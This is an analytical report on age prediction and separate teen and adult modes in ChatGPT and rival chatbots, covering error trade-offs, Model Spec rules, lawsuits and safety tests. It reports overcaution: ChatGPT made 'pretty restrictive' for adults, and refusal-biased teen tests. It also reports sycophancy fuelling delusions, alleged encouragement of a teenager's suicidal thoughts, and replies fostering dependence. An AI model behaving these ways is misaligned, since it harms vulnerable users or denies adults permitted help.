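A system like this usually scores each account on how likely its owner is to be a minor, and gives accounts above a cut-off the teenage version. OpenAI hasn't published its method, but any such cut-off involves the same trade-off as the challenge age for face scans. Some 19-year-olds use a chatbot much as 16-year-olds do, so a lower cut-off catches more 16-year-olds but also restricts more 19-year-olds.

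A simple model shows how quickly the cost to adults can rise. Suppose that the scores of adults and of minors each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the average minor scores d standard deviations above the average adult. If the cut-off is t standard deviations above the average adult, then

share of adults restricted = 1 − Φ(t)

share of minors missed = Φ(t − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If d is 2.82, a cut-off that misses 12% of minors restricts 5% of adults. The table shows the effect of moving the cut-off without changing the model, for 100 million minors and 1.1 billion adults.

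| Minors missed | Adults restricted | Number of minors missed | Number of adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 1% | 31 million | 11 million |
| 12% | 5% | 12 million | 55 million |
| 6% | 10% | 6 million | 113 million |
| 3% | 17% | 3 million | 191 million |

Cutting the number of missed minors from 12 million to 6 million restricts another 58 million adults, or about ten for each extra minor caught. Halving the number again, to 3 million, restricts about 26 more adults for each extra minor caught. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the pattern is common because the last minors to be caught are those who look most like adults.

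A better model can reduce both errors. If d rose to 3.5, OpenAI could miss the same 12% of minors while restricting only 1% of adults. Using more signals might achieve that, but OpenAI would have to analyse more of what people do and say.

### Which mistake costs the company more

The law mostly punishes companies for failing to identify minors, and the penalties in Adam's Law and New York's law don't apply when a company gives an adult the teenage version by mistake.

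What a user tells the chatbot may also create liability. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* cites FTC guidance that a company may, in certain circumstances, have actual knowledge of a child's age when the child states it. Some state laws treat wilful disregard of a user's age as actual knowledge. COPPA wouldn't cover the 13-year-old in Fowler's test, but California's SB 243 protects any user under 18 whom the operator knows to be a minor. If the chatbot repeats a user's age, a court might have to decide whether OpenAI "knows" it.

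OpenAI, however, has a commercial reason not to set the cut-off too low. Its *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that adults on the Free tier or the Go subscription may see advertisements, while teenagers see none on any tier. OpenAI therefore loses advertising income when the system mistakes an adult on either plan for a minor, and misclassified adults who pay for a subscription may cancel it.

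The New York law may make age prediction less useful from January 2027, because the state has not decided whether guessing age from behaviour will count as an approved age check. If it does not count, adults whom ChatGPT has correctly identified as adults will also need to verify their age to keep all their features. OpenAI could ask them through its existing notice of compulsory verification.

### Adults who would rather leave

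During the early rollout in November 2025, PiunikaWeb collected complaints from subscribers who threatened to move to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. One asked why paying by credit card did not prove that they were an adult. A card is imperfect evidence, since a parent may pay for a child's account, but accepting one would spare many adults a face scan. Another subscriber replied to OpenAI's email that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and OpenAI corrected their age without asking for identification. OpenAI's current help page describes only Persona's check.

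After the January launch, one Reddit user quoted by TechRadar wrote that if OpenAI asked for a selfie, "I'll cancel my subscription and delete my account". Others suspected that the company was preparing for full identity checks. Such posts show that some adults object strongly to the check itself, not just to being misjudged, but not how many people cancelled their subscriptions or deleted their accounts.

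*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed Reddit posts about companion chatbots, including one from a user who quit after encountering a restricted mode and a face check. The post is weak evidence about adults on ChatGPT because it does not name the service. The researchers also selected posts that a language model judged to be by teenagers, so this user may have been a teenager.

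Any departures have not stopped ChatGPT's growth. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million individual subscribers in February 2026. By early December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying users, though the subscriber and paying-user counts may not cover the same groups. A million cancellations might not be visible in totals this large, but growth on this scale gives OpenAI little commercial reason to abandon the system.

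### Different checks in different countries

OpenAI applies the same basic system in many countries, with some variation. When it launched age prediction in January 2026, it delayed the EU rollout by some weeks "to account for regional requirements", which it did not specify. Altman had already said the company might ask for identification "in some cases or countries".

In Italy, Persona may require both a selfie and a government document, while in other countries one of them may be enough. An adult in Italy who is wrongly treated as a teenager may therefore have to reveal more than an adult elsewhere to restore the adult settings. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference, but a possible cause is the Garante's 2023 demand for a stronger age check on ChatGPT.

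These differences show that OpenAI can vary the timing of a protection and the proof it demands by location. It therefore had no technical need to predict ages in places that don't require age checks. It may have preferred a single system because it was cheaper, because lawsuits could follow a death anywhere, or because it thought teenagers everywhere needed the protection. If New York's law requires adults there to verify their age, OpenAI could send its verification notice only to them.

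## What ChatGPT may say to teenagers and to adults

How much an adult loses by being placed in ChatGPT for Teens depends on how much its rules differ from the adult ones. OpenAI's Model Spec sets general rules for all users and adds a section for those under 18. Some limits adults complain about are in the general rules, so proving their age doesn't remove them.

### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles section to its Model Spec on 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for ChatGPT: to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. ChatGPT should also take extra care with suicide, eating disorders, drugs, dangerous activities,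 graphic material, and sexual or romantic role-play, and with teenagers' requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

The first commitment departs furthest from the general rules, which leave decisions to the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about the risk of "paternalism or worse" when a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. If an adult is about to send an angry email, ChatGPT may suggest that they could regret it, but the adult decides whether to send it. ChatGPT should not, however, help a 15-year-old hide symptoms from a parent.

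OpenAI tightened the section in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The new version blocks romantic and sexual role-play and also covers how ChatGPT presents itself. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, foster emotional dependence, or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings or a body. It should not call itself the user's friend unprompted, and it should refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit". Several of these limits resemble clauses in Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed about three weeks later.

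### Separate rules and shared ones

OpenAI reorganised its general rules on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

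Mowshowitz compared the new text with the previous one and found the red lines unchanged and the document similar overall in philosophy and practice. So the rules for adults in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the table uses for erotica and consciousness, probably still apply in substance.

| Subject | Teenagers | Adults | Separate or shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica | No sexual role-play, even if it isn't explicit | No erotica unless the context, such as science or art, justifies it | Shared limit, stricter for teenagers |
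| Romance | No romantic language or role-play | Flirtation if the user asks for it | Separate |
| Suicide and self-harm | No encouragement, and no suicide scenes in fiction | No encouragement, but help with fiction | Shared, except for fiction |
| Emotional reliance | No posing as a friend or as a substitute for real relationships | No encouragement of exclusive or dependent relationships | Shared limit, stricter for teenagers |
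| Consciousness | No claim or hint of feelings or consciousness | No confident claim either way | Separate |
| Weapons and violence | Narrower answers on weapons, and no first-person violent role-play | New safeguards against violence | Partly shared |

The entries on flirtation and fiction come from Altman's September 2025 statement. He wrote that ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask for it and help them write a story depicting a suicide, but should do neither for teenagers. The shared limit on dependent relationships appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model.

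The last row is the newest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reported on 30 October that OpenAI would narrow the answers ChatGPT gives teenagers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless. In the same announcement, OpenAI added safeguards for everyone and limited ChatGPT's reconstructions of past mass attacks. It expected to start introducing the changes within weeks.

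An adult who verifies their age therefore gains less than they might expect. They can flirt with ChatGPT, write darker fiction and get fuller answers about subjects such as weapons, alcohol and dieting, but they still don't get graphic erotica or a companion that encourages them to depend on it.

OpenAI applies both sets of rules with the same models. It used additional safety data to train GPT-5.6's behaviour towards teenagers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it built the teenage rules into post-training, the stage that shapes a model's responses after it has learned from large amounts of text. Astra is meant to apply these rules to users known or predicted to be under 18. A protection trained into a shared model therefore need not affect adults if the service supplies the user's age group and the model reliably acts on it.

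OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and adds fewer judgmental caveats, which is mild evidence that the extra training has not made the model more restrictive for everyone. The company doesn't report how often Astra applies the teenage limits to adults by mistake.

### Restrictions after the Raine lawsuit

The shared rules on emotional distress became stricter in the autumn of 2025. In August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from telling his family. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that the company denies the allegations.

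In October 2025 the Raines extended their case to the Model Spec, alleging that OpenAI had weakened its instructions before their son died. They said earlier guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, whereas the May 2024 Spec required it not to change the subject or leave the conversation. Refusing may not be safer, because it could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. But if a court accepts the argument, a company could be liable for what it writes in its model specification as well as for its model's output.

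In late September, OpenAI introduced parental controls and a routing system that applied to adults too. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that the system detects emotionally sensitive conversations and switches them partway through to GPT-5-thinking, the model OpenAI considered best equipped for high-stakes conversations.

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that the updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which check, among other things, for replies that break its policies on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI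 trained the model to recognise when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support and to encourage them to turn to other people and professional help, and would expect the same of future models.

None of these changes depended on the user's age. ChatGPT could switch a 50-year-old who wrote about a bereavement to a different model mid-conversation. In mid-October 2025, Altman acknowledged on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He added that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems.

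Youth protection law probably played only a small part. California's SB 243, which requires a suicide protocol for users of all ages, became law about ten days after the model update. OpenAI could have been anticipating the bill, but the lawsuit was a more immediate threat. The company introduced routing about five weeks after the Raines sued, alongside parental controls.

The lawsuit can't be the whole explanation either. According to the OpenAI addendum, the company was already working on better tests for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 earlier in August. OpenAI was also under pressure over adult users. GPT-4o, an earlier model, tended to flatter and agree with users, which contributed to some people's delusions. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly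 users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people a week, presumably mostly adults.

The lawsuit therefore probably sped up and expanded changes that OpenAI had already begun. The changes count as spillover to the extent that a teenager's death prompted them, but OpenAI also had good reason to protect adults for their own sake. That reason grew stronger in November 2025, when lawyers filed seven more suits against the company in California, six of them on behalf of adults.

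### The promise and shelving of adult mode

In the same October post, Altman promised that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases. It would allow erotica for verified adults in December, once it had introduced age checks more fully, so the promise depended on child protection measures from the start.

Adult mode didn't arrive in December. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, whose title accused the company of "sterilizing art", a user complained that ChatGPT's replies said it would never allow explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. Age prediction went live in January 2026, still without adult mode. By March, according to Engadget, OpenAI had ruled out pornographic audio, images and video, leaving only text. It shelved the plan later that month.

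The age prediction system reportedly failed to recognise about 12% of minors, which was one reason for alarm. But if child safety had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have kept to Altman's original condition and offered erotica only to adults who had verified their age by showing Persona their face or a document. Some teenagers would still have borrowed a parent's account, but far fewer than 12% would have got in through a wrong prediction. OpenAI shelved even this version, which suggests that it had other reasons too.

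Staff and investors probably supplied some of them. Keegan's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting described concern about the plan inside OpenAI, and the Financial Times reported that both staff and investors had objected. Erotic conversation could also have made adults more emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had begun to test for such reliance as a safety problem. Replika had already shown how attached adults could become to an erotic chatbot and how much its withdrawal could distress them.

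No statute in force in March 2026 required OpenAI to abandon the plan, though it may have worried about future laws or about lawsuits over minors who got past the age check. Adam's Law and New York's law did not exist yet, and neither prohibits erotica for adults who have passed an age check. The Texas law upheld in *Paxton* applies only to sites with a large share of sexual material, so it probably would not have covered ChatGPT.

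OpenAI does not appear to have revived adult mode by early December 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company's system card for the models that ChatGPT adopted on 6 August, describes an extra block intended to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, with further restrictions for suspected minors. The block matters because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% at avoiding disallowed sexual content on difficult prompts, a statistically significant drop from its predecessor's 97.0%.

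### OpenAI's tests of the teenage rules

The same card contains OpenAI's first published tests of how well its models follow its rules for teenagers. OpenAI took difficult examples from real use and measured how often the replies stayed within its policy. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the previous default model.

| Under-18 test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
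| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |

These figures show where the rules are hardest to follow. Even the newer model broke the eating disorder policy in almost one in five replies, but the self-harm policy in only about one in 77. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the figures don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary conversations.

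The card reports gains in some categories but no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. This is surprising for eating disorders, where the score rose by 17 percentage points. If OpenAI tested the models on independent sets of prompts, a rise that large would miss the usual significance threshold only if each model received fewer than about 50 prompts. Either the test was small or OpenAI used a stricter comparison, and either way the table is weak evidence of progress.

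According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra then outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including emotional reliance, the only one in which Sol had scored lower than its predecessor. The largest gains were again in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, where there was the most room for improvement. OpenAI ran these tests with the under-18 protections switched on, so they measure how Astra behaves once ChatGPT has identified a user as a teenager and don't cover teenagers it mistakes for adults.

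OpenAI has kept up the practice. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in October, have sections on users under 18. Before the independent tests, Torney and Radesky had counted such evaluations among "the right commitments".

The under-18 tests count only prohibited replies, so they are biased towards restriction. A model that refused to discuss food, sex or sadness with any teenager would score close to 100%. OpenAI checks for unnecessary refusals in its general tests, but reports no such result for the teenage rules. An adult misclassified as under 18 would want to know that result, as would a 17-year-old with an ordinary question about contraception.

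### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teenage version, with more than 4,000 prompts in total. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

Its most worrying results concern teenagers in crisis. Three psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a referral. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. The table gives the results for the 201 prompts.

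| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall varied by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also asked follow-up questions much less often, such as whether the teenager still felt faint. Nearly all the earlier replies contained a question, compared with 13% of the later ones.

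Clinicians nevertheless judged much of the later advice sound. When a tester posed as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to name a minimum calorie count, identified signs of physical danger, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The Under-18 Principles also call for the increased encouragement to involve an adult.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's high score on self-harm because OpenAI counted replies that avoided prohibited content, while the institute counted replies that offered help. A sympathetic reply that omits a hotline passes OpenAI's test but may fail the institute's. The institute also found that ChatGPT generally did not facilitate self-harm or disordered eating.

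The institute found little sign of the tightened rules on companionship. It sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and the replies after the launch were mostly equivalent to the earlier ones. Asked for its favourite colour, ChatGPT answered "Probably deep blue". When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

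Explicit limits worked better. ChatGPT refused every request for overtly romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It was less reliable when the role was only implied. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner would. It also declined to role-play a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence. It seems easier to train a model to refuse a recognisable kind of request than to follow a rule about tone, which affects every reply.

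The before-and-after comparison can't show that the teenage settings caused the decline in crisis referrals. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, during the first round, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second. The institute also didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed. These weaknesses affect the comparison more than the later results, in which ChatGPT still left out about a quarter of the warranted crisis resources.

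The institute didn't run the same mental health prompts on adult accounts, so its tests can't show whether teenagers get better help than adults. It found almost no difference in how OpenAI handles the two groups' conversations for training. OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default, as it does on adults', unless the teenager or a parent opts out.

### Too much protection or too little

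Some adults complain that OpenAI treats them like children. Their case is strongest on erotica, which remains unavailable even to someone who has shown Persona a passport. They also have a case on routing, because a person who chose one model didn't agree to be switched to another when the subject became emotional. Many users had already objected in August 2025 when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which some were devoted to. Age checks can't settle this complaint while the restriction is in the rules that apply to both teenagers and adults.

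The complaint has weakened in other areas. The 2026 Model Spec puts more emphasis on people's own choices, and Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. But OpenAI also retired some guidance that affected how the model treated people. Mowshowitz regrets the removal of instructions to be kind and to love humanity, which he considers more than matters of style.

The opposite complaint is that adults lack protections they also need. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT to hint at feelings when it talks to a 17-year-old, but the rule stops applying at 18. Turning 18 doesn't make a lonely person less likely to grow attached to a chatbot. Six of the seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 involved adults, and the Replika users who mourned their companions had bought a product that now officially excludes minors.

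Adults share some protections, but these can weaken when OpenAI changes its models. In simulated conversations designed to provoke unsafe replies about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within policy 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but saw no increase in undesirable replies during live trials. The drop was on the general test, while the same model's self-harm scores for teenagers improved slightly.

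OpenAI could let adults switch on the teenage limits they want. This would respect both the adults who want fewer restrictions and those who want more. But the people most attached to ChatGPT might be the least likely to change the setting. A protective default that adults could turn off would reach more of them, but other adults would then have to ask for a warmer chatbot.

The two complaints mostly concern different rules. People who feel treated like children usually want access to subjects such as sex and violence in fiction, while those who want more protection usually worry about simulated affection and dependence. OpenAI could therefore address both by allowing adults more subjects and limiting how far ChatGPT imitates a person who cares about them. At present it does nearly the reverse, blocking graphic erotica for everyone and reserving its strictest rules on implied feelings for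 teenagers. Adults who want a romantic companion would object to limits on simulated affection.

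## How other AI companies met the same pressure

OpenAI responded to lawsuits and regulators by making separate versions of ChatGPT for teenagers and adults. Other companies under similar pressure chose different designs. Character.AI closed its main feature to minors, Anthropic limits Claude to adults, Google and Meta admit teenagers but give them stricter settings, and xAI barely separates teenagers from adults. None of these five gave everyone a single cautious version, though all of them apply some rules to every user.

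### The FTC's questions and the states' letters

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The orders went to Alphabet (Google's parent), Character.AI, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the orders did not require the companies to change their chatbots.

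In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned about a dozen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that they would answer for it if they knowingly harmed children. Reuters had just reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, a passage Meta then removed. In December, dozens of attorneys general wrote again, this time about "sycophantic and delusional" replies, and asked for independent audits. The second letter covered adults as well as children, so a company that complied would have changed its chatbot for everyone.

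The letters were not binding, but their signatories can sue under consumer protection law. State legislators added to the pressure with nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose's count.

Character.AI, Google, Meta and xAI all received the FTC's questions and the states' letters, yet their designs differ widely. This pressure may explain when the companies acted, but not why one excluded teenagers and another kept admitting them. That difference depends more on each company's business and the particular claims against it.

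### Character.AI

Character.AI, the defendant in the *Garcia* case, tried separate versions for minors and adults before it turned to excluding minors. On the day in October 2024 that the family sued, it introduced changes to block sexual dialogue with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It later added parental controls and a separate model for teenagers. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that the company had also begun to remove some content from the platform, which could affect adults too.

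On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, its main feature, by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would gradually shrink, as Fortune (2025) reported. Minors could still read their old chats and create images and interactive stories.

Character.AI first estimates users' ages from information it already has. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that the company would judge users' ages by the type of character they chose to talk to, and Futurism described an in-house tool that analyses their chats. When the system predicts that a user is under 18, it immediately moves them to the restricted version. An adult can then send a selfie to Persona, which also checks ages for ChatGPT. Persona asks for an identity document only if the selfie is inconclusive,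 according to PiunikaWeb.

Some adults could not use this route at first. In mid-November, PiunikaWeb (2025) found adults who had been warned they would lose chat but had no verification option in their settings. When the ban took effect, the company offered verification only in the United States, where the rollout was still under way. It told people placed in the wrong age group to contact support, PiunikaWeb reported. The ban extended beyond the United States, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the same cut-off date for users under 18.

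Many other adults noticed no age check. Some American users never saw a prompt, probably because the system had already classed them as adults. ParentsTogether, a campaign group, found that the company did not verify the ages of people who opened new adult accounts. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users only had to enter a date of birth, which they could easily falsify.

Adults kept open-ended chat, with looser filters than minors had. Community guidelines archived by ConductAtlas in 2026 describe an under-18 model with "additional and more conservative classifiers" than the adult one. The guidelines also prohibit all users from promoting or glorifying self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, including through extreme fitness content.

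In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI attributed the ban partly to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism noted that the company did not mention the lawsuits, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the ban to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. Legal pressure therefore probably caused the ban, although no statute required it. California's SB 243, which had just passed, does not require companies to exclude minors.

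In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, a critic objected that the age limit would leave adults exposed to the same design. Minors made up about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, so the company could exclude them at a modest cost, but dropping open-ended chat for adults would have ended most of its business.

### What the bankruptcy means for adults' chats

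Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its blog post *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, first reported by 404 Media. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. It would have lost a lot of money even with its teenage users, so the ban probably did not cause the bankruptcy.

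Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The draft sale contract omitted all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the data on offer included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

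On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm backed by the investment company Octave Advisors, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. It will receive other users' accounts and chat histories so those users can keep using the service. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

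If the court approves these terms, a user's recorded age will determine whether their conversations pass to the buyer. If the company recorded a teenager as an adult, the buyer could get their intimate chats, while an adult recorded as a minor might lose characters they had spent years creating. The terms give minors extra protection, but adults who don't want the buyer to have their chats have to delete their accounts.

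### Anthropic

Anthropic has required users of its Claude app to be at least 18 since it opened the service to the public in 2023. The rule predates the state chatbot laws and the FTC's inquiry, which did not include Anthropic. Fear of liability may have contributed to the rule, but there is no good evidence that a particular law caused it. Anthropic has earned most of its income from businesses and developers, so it had less to lose than Character.AI by turning teenagers away.

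Claude users confirm that they are at least 18 when they create an account. In December 2025 Anthropic explained how it looks for users who lied about their age. If a user says in a conversation that they are a minor, a classifier flags the chat for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is under 18. The company was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. It now has a help page called *Age assurance on Claude*.

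An adult whom Anthropic wrongly identifies as a minor could lose the whole account, while under OpenAI's design the adult would lose only the adult version. In the earlier comparison, this raises v, the loss to each misjudged adult, to the value of the whole service. A company in this position has reason to act only on strong evidence, such as an explicit statement of age, but more minors will then go undetected.

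Minors excluded from Anthropic's app can still reach Claude through other products, because Anthropic lets outside developers build on it for minors if they add safeguards. The company therefore addresses age in its constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave and is its counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should by default treat a user as a reasonably trusted adult member of the public. If there are signs that the user is a minor, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate replies, but it should not guess someone's age from inconclusive evidence.

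Unlike ChatGPT's system, this approach lets Claude respond to what it learns in a conversation without waiting for an account to change category. Mistaking an adult for a minor can also do less harm, because one cautious reply doesn't move them to a teenage version. But the adult may not know about the mistake, so they have nothing to appeal.

Excluding minors has not made Claude much more permissive for adults. Under Anthropic's constitution, adults can ask Claude to swear, to criticise their work harshly, or to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles and show no signs of risk. But Anthropic's usage policy prohibits erotic chat and other sexually explicit material for everyone.

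An adults-only service's ban on erotica suggests that companies have reasons for such bans beyond protecting minors. The evidence is imperfect, because some minors still get in and outside products use the same model. OpenAI's decision to shelve erotica even for verified adults supports the same conclusion.

Exclusion can also harm teenagers. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people and showed them chatbot replies to invented but realistic messages. The practitioners wanted chatbots to clarify the danger and direct the young person to someone they trust. Cha and colleagues argue that a refusal can discourage a teenager who is already reluctant to ask for help. The study did not test account closures, but the same concern applies if a company disables the account of a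 16-year-old who has just described abuse. The constitution's instruction to adapt to minors is therefore still useful in a service that excludes them.

### Google and Meta

Google lets teenagers use its Gemini chatbot with stricter content limits, and since 2025 it has let younger children use it through accounts that parents manage. In July 2025 it announced a US trial of a model that estimates whether an account holder is under 18 from information such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch. Adults wrongly classified as minors can correct the mistake with a selfie or identity document.

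Google estimates age for an account that people use across many services. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, it can turn off their personalised advertising and Maps history and block adults-only apps, as well as affect YouTube. Some adults would welcome the loss of personalised advertising, but a mistake by Google can affect much more of what a person does online than a mistake by a company that offers only a chatbot.

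Gemini's general policy guidelines apply to adults as well as teenagers. Under them, the model should avoid pornography, erotic content and instructions for self-harm. An adult who proves their age to Google is exempt from the additional teenage limits but not from these rules. In September 2025 Common Sense Media concluded that Gemini's versions for children and teenagers were essentially the adult product with some safety features added. This makes spillover from youth protection to adults less likely, since Google built the teenage version from the adult one rather than designing a cautious product for everyone.

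Meta also separates teenagers from adults. It places Instagram users under 18 in Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings, and uses AI to look for teenagers who gave an adult birth date. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. The suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but were classified as teenagers by Meta's age prediction. Teenagers could still use the general assistant, Meta AI.

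Adults kept access to Meta's AI characters, but an adult whom Meta's system classified as a teenager could lose it. Some restrictions apply even when Meta is certain that a user is an adult. Its policies prohibit chatbots from sexualising children or role-playing sexual encounters between adults and minors, even if the user describes the scene as fiction.

The evidence linking design to legal pressure is stronger for Meta than for Anthropic or Google. In August 2026 Meta agreed to sweeping changes in how minors can use Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*). The changes are part of an $18 billion settlement that relies on AI to work out which users are children, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Meta was already predicting users' ages before the settlement, but now has a strong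 reason to continue.

The settlement also affects adults, because Meta has to analyse their accounts to find the minors among them. Ortutay reports that digital rights groups worry that someone could leak, hack or misuse the information. Google's connection to legal pressure is less specific. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) describes Google, Meta, TikTok and Roblox as stepping up age detection while public and regulatory opinion turns against them.

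### Grok and the romantic apps

xAI's Grok is the most permissive of these chatbots. Zhan and colleagues found that its terms of November 2025 admitted users from the age of 13 while warning of "sexual situations, violence, [and] crude humour". Apart from a basic reporting channel, the documents described no protections for minors. xAI had issued these terms less than two months after it received the FTC's questions, so the inquiry had not led it to raise the minimum age.

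The finding comes from a comparison of six romantic AI platforms, three Western (Replika, Nomi and Grok's companion character Ani) and three Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Zhan and colleagues chose popular services that run on large language models, then examined their privacy policies and terms of service. Two researchers coded all the documents independently, and the team discussed doubtful cases to resolve them. They did not calculate how often the coders agreed, and they describe the study as preliminary.

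The Chinese apps use real-name checks to identify suspected minors and then restrict their accounts. Maoxiang has the strictest system. An account in its minor mode can't create, comment, share or spend money, and if the real-name check shows that a user is a minor, they can't leave this mode until they turn 18. The English-language apps rely on little more than a declaration of age. Replika and Nomi say they are for adults and may delete minors' accounts, but they don't explain in their documents how they would find them.

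An adult on a Chinese app is not anonymous to the company, which matters especially when the conversations are romantic. But they are less likely than a ChatGPT user to be mistaken for a teenager because of their habits. On Nomi or Grok, both adults and children can avoid identification.

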